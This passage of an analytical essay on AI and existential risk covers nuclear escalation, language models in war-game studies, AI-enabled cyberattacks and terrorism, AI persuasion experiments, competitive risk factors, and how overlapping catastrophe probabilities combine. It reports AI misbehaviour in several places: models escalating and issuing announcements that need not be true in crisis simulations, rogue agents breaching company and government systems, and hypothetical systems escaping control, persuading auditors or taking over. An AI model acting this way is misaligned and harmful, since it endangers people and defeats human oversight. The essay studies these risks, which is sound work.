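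AI could also affect the decision to use force. Samuel Martin's report for the Center on Long-Term Risk lists miscalculation by automated systems as a possible cause of unintended escalation. If one side uses AI to plan and respond in minutes, the other has less time to check whether a warning is real, and may automate as well. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) expect AI systems to become part of states' deliberations about whether to use force.

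Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, have promised in some form to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). But a president making the final choice may be choosing from options that an AI system wrote, after reading an AI system's assessment of what the enemy is about to do. States also have an incentive to break this promise. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more believable when it is backed by an automated system, because people then have less power to call it off.

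### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have put language models into simulated crises to see how they would behave or what they would advise. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, all five models showed some escalation. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and changes in the scenario's description easily swayed them.

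Payne's newer experiment gave the models more freedom. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Both sides moved at the same time on each turn, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, but the announcements did not have to be true. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and only that model knew about it.

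The nuclear taboo, states' widely shared reluctance to use nuclear weapons, did not restrain the models. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and no model gave way or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence. Deadlines changed the results drastically. Against the other models, Claude won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. Testing GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would therefore have made it seem passive.

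Every game had a winner, and 86% ended in a knockout. A real crisis can end without a winner. The Cuban missile crisis ended because both leaders accepted less than victory, and a model that treats a crisis as a contest may never look for such a compromise. It is hard to tell from the games whether the models would also refuse to compromise when advising a real government or were just playing to win.

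Jensen and colleagues tested single decisions instead of long games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on nuclear escalation, and the researchers varied which real country was making the decision. Eight models from the United States and China answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu AI's GLM, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

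All five answers to the same question agreed in only 43% of the escalation prompts, so an official who asked once would often get advice that a second attempt would contradict. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when North Korea was making the decision. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three models choose nuclear options more often. In separate work by Touchent, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

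On the evidence of these experiments, the models' advice is not steady enough to rely on, and the people reading it may not know that it could easily have been different. The percentages are not probabilities of nuclear war. Most of the scenarios have no correct answer, and Jensen and colleagues accept that it may be sensible to give different advice to different countries. A fixed list of options can also leave out the answer a model would otherwise have given. The models tested are already several versions old, so any government considering a newer one would have to repeat the tests.

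If AI helped start a nuclear war, most of humanity might survive the explosions. The greater danger to the survivors would probably be hunger, because smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. The famine would be an existential catastrophe only if it killed everyone or left the survivors permanently unable to rebuild. Grey and Segerie cite a 2020 analysis in which Rodriguez judges irrecoverable collapse possible but extremely unlikely. It is therefore easier to argue that AI makes nuclear war more likely than that it makes such a war more likely to end in extinction or permanent collapse. The main exception is Martin's scenario in which AI leads to weapons more destructive than nuclear ones, which would make a war more severe as well as more likely.

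### Cyberattacks

AI's progress towards real-world harm has been most visible in hacking. An attacker needs to find a flaw in a computer system, use it to get in, and stay there long enough to steal or break something. Each stage used to take skilled people days or weeks, but large numbers of AI agents can now do much of that work. About 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* reports that rogue agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of company and government systems in the United States and Australia in 2026.

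In the same article, the computer scientist Stephen Casper, who worked on the pre-mortem, said models at the level of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are "very superhumanly good" at persistent attacks and at finding flaws. He thinks models not much stronger than these might be enough for large attacks on important infrastructure. The government institutes that test AI in Britain and the United States also treat a major AI-enabled cyberattack as a credible concern. Developers can currently control who uses their strongest models, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about six months behind. Casper therefore expects an open-weight model with similar hacking skills by around Christmas 2026.

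Defenders can use the same models to find flaws and fix them first. The Cipher Brief says defences have become much stronger since 2010, when Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser, imagined a cyberattack that left modern cities without heating, hospitals or working banks. The balance between attack and defence will vary, because a large software company can fix a flaw in days, while a water company may run machinery whose software nobody has updated for ten years. Casper expects a temporary period of disruption.

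A cyberattack alone seems unlikely to end humanity, because engineers can restore power and reinstall software, and people have lived without either. An attack could kill many people by disabling hospitals or water supplies during a cold winter, but the harm would shrink as services came back. In the worst cases, a cyberattack would lead to some other danger. An attacker could feed false signals to a system that warns of nuclear attack, steal research on dangerous pathogens, or seize the military robots that Davidson and colleagues worried about. An AI system might also use hacking to hide inside the company that made it, as Cotra described. It therefore makes most sense to classify a cyberattack as a step towards these outcomes.

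### How far a major terrorist attack is from an existential catastrophe

In October 2026 the Belfer Center at Harvard Kennedy School published the pre-mortem by Casper and his colleagues. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it happened. Casper's team imagined the first major terrorist attack carried out with AI's help and looked for the mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that might lead to it. They ended with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that later events could prove wrong.

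Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the study counts an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, thresholds that some AI laws use to define a critical incident. He thinks the attackers would most likely use either a company's poorly protected model or an open-weight one. Stripping the safeguards from an open model costs a few thousand dollars at most, and Casper said about 15,000 models with their refusals removed were available on Hugging Face. He considers an attack a credible risk within months or a year or two, and says one will happen eventually. He cited an attack in India, whose planners had consulted AI models about poisons such as ricin, as evidence that some of the capability exists.

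Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist group in Nigeria, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. They told her that the group had used leading AI models since 2023 to handle captured weapons, make bombs deadlier, study failed attacks and protect its communications. She accepts that none of the known cases has led to a mass-casualty attack of the kind that AI companies and security services warn about. Her interviews fit the forecast in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". An armed group that gets a little better at everything will kill more people, but it will still need members, weapons and somewhere to hide.

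An attack that only just met the Belfer Center's threshold would be a terrible crime but a very small event for humanity as a whole. Grey and Segerie reserve the word "catastrophic" for harm to about 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people today, which is about 16 million times the threshold of 50 people. Even the 1918 influenza pandemic, which they give as an example, falls short of 10%, since it killed 50 to 100 million of nearly two billion people. The financial threshold of a billion dollars is also low, at a thousandth of the damage in the fourth step of Carlsmith's argument.

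In an interview with Stone in *Assessing the Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*, the terrorism researcher Gary Ackerman defined existential terrorism as terrorism that wipes out humanity or leaves too few people for it to survive. Most terrorists want something that extinction would make impossible, such as a state, a religious community or a place in history. Far fewer people would therefore attempt existential terrorism than would attack a city, and counting ordinary attacks would greatly overstate their number.

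The size of past attacks is also a poor guide to the size of the worst ones, because some weapons spread by themselves. The damage from a bomb or a poison is limited by the attackers' supply. A computer worm can copy itself between machines, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017, but engineers can repair or replace the machines it disables. A contagious pathogen also spreads without further help, and the deaths it causes can't be reversed. An outbreak could begin with fewer than 50 victims, below the legal threshold for a critical incident, and still reach every continent.

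## AI and the conditions that make any catastrophe more likely

Some conditions make nuclear war, an engineered pandemic and an AI takeover all more likely. Hostile governments share fewer warnings, a misinformed public supports bad decisions, and companies in a close race test their products less. AI could worsen each of these conditions without any single AI system causing a disaster.

### Measuring a risk factor

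In *The precipice*, Ord proposes measuring such risk factors with a method adapted from research on global health. Health researchers sort deaths by cause, such as cancer or heart disease, but they also ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked. Ord's method similarly estimates total existential risk over some period when a factor is at its lowest, present and highest levels. The difference in risk between the lowest and present levels is what the factor contributes now, and the difference between the present and highest levels is how much more it could add.

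Suppose, with invented numbers, that existential risk this century is 10%, but would be 6% if the great powers trusted each other completely and 18% if they were as hostile as possible. Hostility would then contribute 4 percentage points today and could add 8 more. If AI moved the world a quarter of the way from present hostility to the worst case, and risk rose linearly with hostility, AI would add 2 percentage points by increasing hostility alone.

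Ord's figures are rough. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he put total existential risk this century at about one in six. If great-power war accounts for a tenth of that, it contributes about 1.7 percentage points. He argues that all natural risks together, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, can't be much above one in 10,000 per century, because humanity has already survived about 2,000 centuries. If natural risk were even 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion. On these figures, great-power war contributes more than a hundred times as much existential risk this century as all natural causes combined.

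The method changes one factor at a time, so the contributions of different factors don't simply add up. In the invented example, ending reckless competition between AI developers might also lower the risk from 10% to 6%. If the disasters this prevents require both hostile states and reckless developers, removing either factor prevents them, and removing both still lowers the risk by only 4 points.

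### Distrust between states

Past wars have not threatened humanity's survival. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (2022), a forum post by a writer using the name poppinfresh, notes that the Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, so a war would have to be roughly 30 times as severe to kill everyone. The post gives a 35% chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers before 2100, and a 1% to 2% chance that great-power war leads to an existential disaster by then. The author had no academic background in the subject and expected some of the underlying probabilities to change tenfold with more research. In *Great power conflict*, 80,000 Hours guesses that the chance of an existential catastrophe caused directly by war in the next century is between 0.05% and 2%.

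These estimates leave out much of what makes hostility a risk factor, since hostility does damage even if nobody fights. It makes agreements harder to reach. The United States and Russia, for example, reportedly held up a strong treaty on autonomous weapons. It also pushes governments into large, risky investments in new weapons. The Cold War never became a direct war between the superpowers, but it produced most of the world's nuclear weapons and the submarines and missiles that carry them. poppinfresh considered these effects too uncertain to model, partly because some of them reduce risk. Frightened states also invest in defences, and states that act independently are less likely to all make the same mistake, as they might have if every country had copied the United States' response to Covid-19.

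AI could increase distrust between governments because its capabilities are hard to observe from outside. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but a data centre looks much the same whether it is running a shopping website or designing weapons. A government that cannot tell how strong its rival's AI is may assume the worst. If AI abilities grow quickly, it may also fear that it will soon be too weak to bargain, like the declining power in Fearon's model. In 2022 poppinfresh did not consider military AI an arms race because it took up only a small share of military budgets, but that judgement predates ChatGPT's release.

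Most of the added existential risk would probably come from dangers that states can reduce only by cooperating. A government that distrusts its rival will not let foreign inspectors into its biological laboratories or tell the rival about an accident in one of them. It would also hesitate to restrain its own AI companies. Distrust therefore raises the risks of a pandemic and of AI takeover even if the two states never go to war.

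### Public knowledge and persuasion

Societies need reasonably accurate shared beliefs to deal with emergencies. People won't follow a quarantine if they don't believe the disease exists, and a parliament may reject a useful treaty because voters have been misled about it. AI can easily produce false material, but the best evidence so far is about how well it persuades people.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first published in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders, who tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations across four experiments. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages about it with a human or an AI system, typically for around 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated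 to politics.

AI beat all the groups of human persuaders, which ranged from ordinary online workers to the winners of a tournament that began with 1,154 people. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with control | AI's lead over them |
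|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Hackenburg's team then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved only slightly, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. Without limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters averaged 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

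Speed seems to matter because it lets AI make more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 for the slowed version. The number of claims predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

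In the fourth experiment, AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence, so AI can change people's behaviour as well as their stated opinions.

The effects faded, however. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. By then, neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The participants had volunteered for paid conversations, and few voters would spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a stranger's chatbot.

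Because the effects fade, one burst of AI propaganda is less likely to distort public opinion permanently. Fading offers less protection when people make a decision soon after the conversation, as in a referendum, or talk to the same system every day. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the real-world effect may depend on how often people converse with AI. They also point out that the companies behind the most persuasive systems could influence public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Officials can be persuaded too, and a misaligned system that talked its auditors into trusting it would be harder to stop. Damaged judgement therefore adds to the risk of takeover as well as to every risk that voters have to understand.

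### Competition that weakens safety

Carlsmith's point that a developer can fall behind its rivals while working on safety applies to more than takeover, because weaker testing raises several risks. A power-seeking system is more likely to go unnoticed, and a model with poor safeguards is more likely to help someone make a pathogen.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a well-documented example of a company changing a safety rule because of competition. It had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped this promise in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

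A reasonable argument for the new rule is that if a careful company stops while careless ones carry on, the careless ones will build the most powerful systems. But if every leading company followed the same rule, none would have to pause while the race was close, which is when each has the strongest reason to cut corners. The old promise was valuable partly because it didn't depend on what anyone else did. The change shows that competitive pressure can alter a written commitment at a company that presents itself as cautious, though it doesn't show how much less safe the company's models became.

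Hostility between states makes this pressure worse, because a government that fears a rival country's AI has a reason to let its own companies hurry. Ord's method would miss some of this effect because it measures each factor while holding the others at their present level.

### How ordinary harms could combine

The best-known AI catastrophe scenarios involve a sudden, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing resources, that kills everyone or permanently cripples humanity. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) calls this decisive risk and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

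In one scenario set in 2040, convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, and hackers routinely break into household devices. Governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts the power across three continents. Financial markets collapse, people who no longer trust official information resist efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The earlier harms are risk factors because a healthier society might have repaired its power grids and carried on after the cyberattack that triggered the collapse.

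In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), Adam Bales of the University of Oxford explains in more detail how such harms could reinforce each other. He breaks the scenario into three claims: AI causes several distinct harms, their combined effect is much worse than the sum of their separate effects, and the total is large enough to cause an existential catastrophe. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world at the start, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI system has unlimited ambitions. His argument therefore does not depend on the fast-improving superintelligence that many sceptics doubt.

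The second claim depends on society's ability to respond to problems. Bales thinks harms from AI could weaken that ability in four ways, making other harms more difficult to handle. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state. Constant emergencies could use up money, staff and public patience, much as Covid-19 left Britain's health service with little capacity for anything else. Rich people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, leaving them little reason to fix what hurts everyone else. Disinformation could stop people agreeing on what the problem is.

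Some of these harms are still small. Bales thinks disinformation campaigns had plausibly had little effect on election results by early 2025, and the WannaCry cyberattack cost Britain's health service £92 million, a serious loss but nowhere near a threat to the state. He claims only that the scenario is plausible enough to investigate.

### What would make the damage permanent

Steady harm from AI can leave a society worse off without ever destroying it, as a simple model with invented numbers shows. Suppose damage to a society is measured from 0 (none) to 100 (complete collapse), and AI-related harms add 4 points a year. If the society repairs 20% of its damage each year, damage levels off at 20, where repairs also come to 4 points a year.

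Now suppose, as Bales argues, that damage also makes repair harder. Let the share repaired each year be 20% × (1 − damage/100), so that a society at 50 repairs only 10%. Damage now settles at about 28. Above about 72, repairs can't keep up with new harms and damage grows every year. A society at 28 can therefore recover from a sudden shock of 40 points but not from one of 50. Without the yearly harms, it would start from 0 and recover from either. Repairs never exceed 5 points a year, so if yearly harms rose above 5, the society would collapse even without a shock.

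Small harms could turn a survivable shock into a fatal one by weakening society's ability to recover. If that effect is slight, society can absorb a great deal of damage.

The model also relies on the harms continuing after a collapse, which is doubtful. Many AI-related harms need electricity, data centres and a working internet. If a collapse shut these down, the yearly harms would stop, and in the model a society with no new harms recovers from any damage below 100. Real collapses can leave other problems, such as famine, but the original source of damage would be largely gone.

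History also suggests that the world would recover from a collapse. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed when it spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can reach every country, but poor evidence that the world can't recover, since economies and daily life did. Connections can also speed recovery, because an undamaged region can send food, engineers and spare parts. A permanent collapse would require nearly every region to fail together. That becomes more likely if they all depend on the same few AI systems, and less likely if countries adopt AI as unevenly as Jedlička expects.

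Something else would therefore have to keep humanity from recovering. It could be a weapon whose damage survivors can't undo, such as an engineered pathogen, or a person or system that benefits from the damaged state and maintains it. Bales's three main routes to permanence are all of the second kind. In the first, a few people or countries use AI to gather extreme power while weakened institutions fail to stop them. In the second, companies and governments hand so many decisions to competing AI systems that people can't take them back, which amounts to gradual disempowerment. In the third, AI systems seize power, which takes less ability and ambition when much of the world already runs on them and nobody can organise resistance.

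Bales's polycrisis is best understood as a condition that makes takeover or gradual disempowerment more likely. As he notes, it can also make pandemics and nuclear war more dangerous, since a society weakened by other crises would cope worse with either. Kasirzadeh's collapse is harder to defend as a separate route to existential catastrophe, because the damage alone would have to prevent recovery.

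Both accounts are also hard to test. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that her account is too complex to be useful by saying that the real world is complex, and she calls for monitoring and computer simulations. This research is sensible, but unless someone specifies in advance how much damage would be too much, almost any series of harmful events could look like accumulation.

### Whether AI could lower the same factors

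The online entry *Existential risk factor* defines an existential security factor as a condition that makes existential catastrophe less likely. AI could strengthen several of these. Bales focuses on how things might go badly, so he deliberately leaves out most of the benefits, but he mentions that AI might improve cyber defences, detect disinformation and make governments more capable. His model shows what could happen if the harms outweigh the benefits, but does not establish whether they will.

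AI could reduce distrust between states by making treaties easier to verify. The image analysis that might help one state find another's missile launchers could also help inspectors check that both are keeping to a treaty. AI systems might one day inspect each other and report only what an agreement requires, as Clifton suggested for bargaining. However, both sides would have to trust the tools, and a government that expects to be caught cheating has a reason to refuse them.

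Better forecasting could warn governments about a famine, an outbreak or a dangerous escalation in time to act. Forecasts help only if people believe them, so this benefit depends on how well informed the public is, which AI could also improve. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which conversations with AI led people to give up conspiracy beliefs, and suggest that AI persuasion could leave citizens better informed. In their own experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Listeners could rarely tell which models were accurate, so the effect on public knowledge would depend mainly on the companies that train them.

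Medicine has the most direct effect on a particular existential risk, that of a pandemic. Ord has recommended technology that detects new diseases early by sequencing every pathogen in a patient with puzzling symptoms. AI could speed up both this detection and the development of vaccines. That would make some mistakes by states and developers less deadly, though it would not make states friendlier or developers more careful.

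Ord's method can also be used to identify cases where AI would raise existential risk even if its good and bad effects were equally likely. In the invented example, changes in hostility can lower existential risk by at most 4 points from its present level but can raise it by up to 8. If AI were equally likely to move hostility a quarter of the way to its best level or a quarter of the way to its worst, it would either remove 1 point or add 2, which raises the risk by half a point on average. If a factor were already close to its worst level, the same even chance would lower the risk on average.

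## How the categories overlap, and what that does to probability estimates

Suppose two companies are racing to release a more capable AI system. One of them cuts its safety tests short and releases a misaligned system, which escapes its developers' control, kills most people with an engineered pathogen and takes over the factories and power stations that still work. The race, the misalignment and the pathogen all contributed, so the catastrophe's category depends on which of these causes is used to classify it.

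### Sorting by first cause, last cause and outcome

If classified by its first cause, the scenario is indirect amplification, because competition is a risk factor. If classified by its last cause, it is direct amplification, because the victims died in an engineered pandemic, which people could cause without AI. If classified by its outcome, it is a takeover, because an AI system holds power at the end. The same event would appear on three different branches of Clarke's tree diagram.

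Classifying by first cause is difficult. The companies may have been racing only because their governments distrusted each other, and that distrust had causes too. Classifying by last cause can hide AI's part completely, since a natural pandemic would kill people in much the same way.

Classifying by outcome can also mislead. Suppose the pathogen kills everyone, and the AI system stops working a month later because nobody is left to maintain its power supply. Nobody holds power at the end, so a strict reading of the outcome rule would move the scenario from takeover to amplification, even though the system did the same things until it stopped working. It is better to ask who took control from humanity, whether or not they kept it, which makes both versions takeovers.

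Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish harm that AI systems drive themselves, harm that people cause with AI's help, and harm that arises from interactions among people, institutions and AI systems. They say that these types overlap, and that competition often works through other mechanisms, such as shortened testing, so it need not be a separate starting event. This is a good reason not to list races as a separate category alongside takeover, because a race usually does its damage through a catastrophe that already has a category.

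### Adding overlapping probabilities

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an existential catastrophe involving takeover is 6%, the chance of one involving amplification is 5%, and the chance of one involving conflict between AI systems is 2%. These add up to 13%, but some catastrophes involve more than one category:

- takeover and amplification: 2%
- takeover and conflict: 1%
- amplification and conflict: 0.5%
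- all three: 0.25%, which is also part of each of the figures above

The sum of 13% counts every catastrophe with two categories twice. Subtracting the three pairs, which come to 3.5%, leaves 9.5%. But the catastrophes involving all three categories have now disappeared, because the sum counted them three times and the subtraction removed them three times. Adding them back gives the true total of 9.75%. In symbols, with T, A and C for the three categories:

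P(T or A or C) = P(T) + P(A) + P(C) − P(T and A) − P(T and C) − P(A and C) + P(T and A and C)

The total probability can't be calculated from the three separate figures without knowing how much the categories overlap. It could be as low as 6%, if every catastrophe involved a takeover, or as high as 13%, if no catastrophe fell into more than one category. Treating the categories as independent gives 12.5%, which is too high here because the same reckless race can make all three more likely at once.

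Another way to avoid double counting is to check the categories in a fixed order and put each catastrophe in the first one that fits. The total is then correct, but each category's share depends on the order.

| Order of checking | Takeover | Amplification | Conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, conflict, amplification | 6% | 2.75% | 1% | 9.75% |
| Amplification, takeover, conflict | 4% | 5% | 0.75% | 9.75% |
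| Conflict, amplification, takeover | 3.25% | 4.5% | 2% | 9.75% |

Two people who agree on how likely every possible future is could therefore put takeover at 6% and 3.25% if they sort the overlapping cases differently. For the same reason, two people who both say 6% may disagree a great deal about how likely those futures are.

Extinction can happen only once, which further complicates the estimates. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a pandemic kills everyone in the 2030s and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance of a takeover in the 2040s. The total risk is 28%, of which takeover makes up 18 points. Preventing the pandemic would lower the total by only 8 points, to 20%, because humanity would still face a 20% chance of takeover in the cases where the pandemic would have killed everyone.

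Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the expected losses from different dangers add up even if one danger tends to cause another, provided that nobody counts the same loss twice. With that precaution, someone could add the expected deaths from cyberattacks to the expected deaths from pandemics, but adding the chance of a major cyberattack to the chance of a major pandemic would not give the chance of a disaster.

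Adding up probability estimates for different AI risks can give a total above 100%, as one expert survey shows. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks. Two of the categories were dangerous capabilities in AI systems and people's use of AI for weapons or cyberattacks, and the researchers acknowledge in their notes that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon "plausibly belongs in both". According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments took no further precautions. Those 18 figures add up to at least 180%. If all 18 were exactly 10% and independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%.

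Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that the highest single figure was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities. The panel's implied chance of at least one catastrophe could therefore be 21.5% or higher, depending on how often the experts had the same disaster in mind. These figures also don't measure existential risk, because a catastrophe meant either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of financial loss, which the costliest hurricanes have caused.

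### The 2020 survey of researchers

The best-known attempt to divide existential risk from AI among scenarios is *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021). The survey was sent to 135 researchers on AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. It asked researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or something else, was responsible.

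| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Influence-seeking systems | Many systems that learned to seek influence fail catastrophically, as in Part 2 of Christiano's essay |
| Goals that are easy to measure | Systems pursue simple targets, and people permanently lose some influence, as in Part 1 |
| War | People fight a catastrophic war that would not have been catastrophic without AI |
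| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war |

The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other", but individual researchers disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. The researchers' median confidence in their own answers was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

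The medians for the three scenarios with misaligned AI add up to no more than 37.5%, yet the median researcher gave the three scenarios 50% in total. Both figures can be right because the median of a total can differ from the sum of the medians. If three researchers each gave 50% to a different scenario and nothing to the other two, the median for each scenario would be zero, but every researcher's total would be 50%. Adding up the published medians would therefore underestimate how worried the researchers were about misaligned AI.

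Clarke and colleagues tried to prevent some double counting through their definitions. Misuse excluded wars that AI had made catastrophic, and the scenario about easily measured goals excluded cases in which either of the other takeover scenarios also happened. But they defined the catastrophe broadly, as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. As a reader pointed out, this would technically include a nuclear war in which AI played no part, if a safe and powerful AI system would have prevented it. Conflict between AI systems had no option of its own, so researchers could only have put it under "other". Most of the scenarios they described there had never appeared in public.

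The researchers' jobs also seem to have influenced their answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that people in policy tended to worry slightly more about war and misuse, and technical researchers slightly more about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, with differences of roughly 10% versus 15%. People may better understand the danger they work on, or may just find it easier to imagine.

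Maxime Riche, a commenter, used the survey results to calculate that work on cooperation was only about half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke doubted that the survey could support such conclusions, because the researchers were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and no field matched a single scenario. Better cooperation, for example, would probably make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. Riche replied that uncertain estimates are still worth using if nobody has better ones, and that the misalignment scenarios did not seem to overlap much with the other two. He was right about uncertainty, but his calculation also needed estimates of how much each field reduces the risk of each scenario, which the researchers had not given.

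### Later surveys

Later surveys have not repeated the 2020 question in a way that would update its results. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field who were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security each gave one overall probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%, according to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*. Respondents interpreted the question differently. One did not count disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future, while another put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment much more likely and not necessarily bad.

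The organisers also asked which dangers deserved more resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeover by people using AI averaged +0.78, and takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. These scores don't show that respondents thought takeover by people was the greater danger, because several said they had favoured neglected problems, and misaligned takeover already receives a great deal of attention. One critic said the organisers had invited people with similar views and given them influential memos about human takeover to read. The organisers accepted that the memos could have had some effect, but thought many attendees had formed their opinions earlier.

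A more recent study does divide AI risk by cause, but its respondents were language models. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models in November 2026 to estimate that risk, and the median answer was 10%. He also made each model choose one primary cause from four. Loss of control over AI accounted for 88% of the answers, competitive pressure for 10% and accidents within organisations for 1%, while hardly any model chose malicious use.

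These percentages show how often the models chose each cause, not how probable each cause is. Suppose every model thought loss of control was 40% likely to be the main cause and the other three were 20% likely each. Loss of control would then get 100% of the answers. Kauk's instructions acknowledged that the causes can interact, but each model still had to choose one, so it could not have recorded that a race had caused the loss of control. He also doubts that the answers are independent judgements, since many probably repeat published surveys of experts. The result is mainly evidence of which scenario dominates the texts and training behind these models.

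### Christiano's numbers from 2023

In 2023 Christiano published estimates that show how much a probability depends on which event it describes. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* (Young, 2023) reproduces them. In these estimates, "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Event | Probability | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build, 7% by smarter systems that AI builds later |
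| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% other deaths, 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

Adding the chance of takeover to the chance that most people die gives 42%, but this double-counts the 11% chance that a takeover kills most people. The chance of takeover, mass death, or both is 31%. Christiano avoided this mistake in his total of 46% by adding to the chance of takeover only the chance of mass death without takeover, and then the chance of failures that involve neither.

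Of the 46%, 24 points come from outcomes other than AI systems taking over. The 9% fits amplification well. The 15% is a mixture that would probably include a permanent dictatorship built on obedient AI, which counts as takeover here because the definition includes control by people who use AI. Moving such cases into takeover would raise Christiano's takeover figure above 22%, perhaps as far as 37%, without changing what he expects to happen.

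A commenter on Young's post objected that a future can be bad without being irreversibly bad. A dictator whom AI kept alive and in power might rule for a thousand years and then change his mind. Counting this as a permanent loss would overstate existential risk, but leaving it out of the estimate would make the future look too good.

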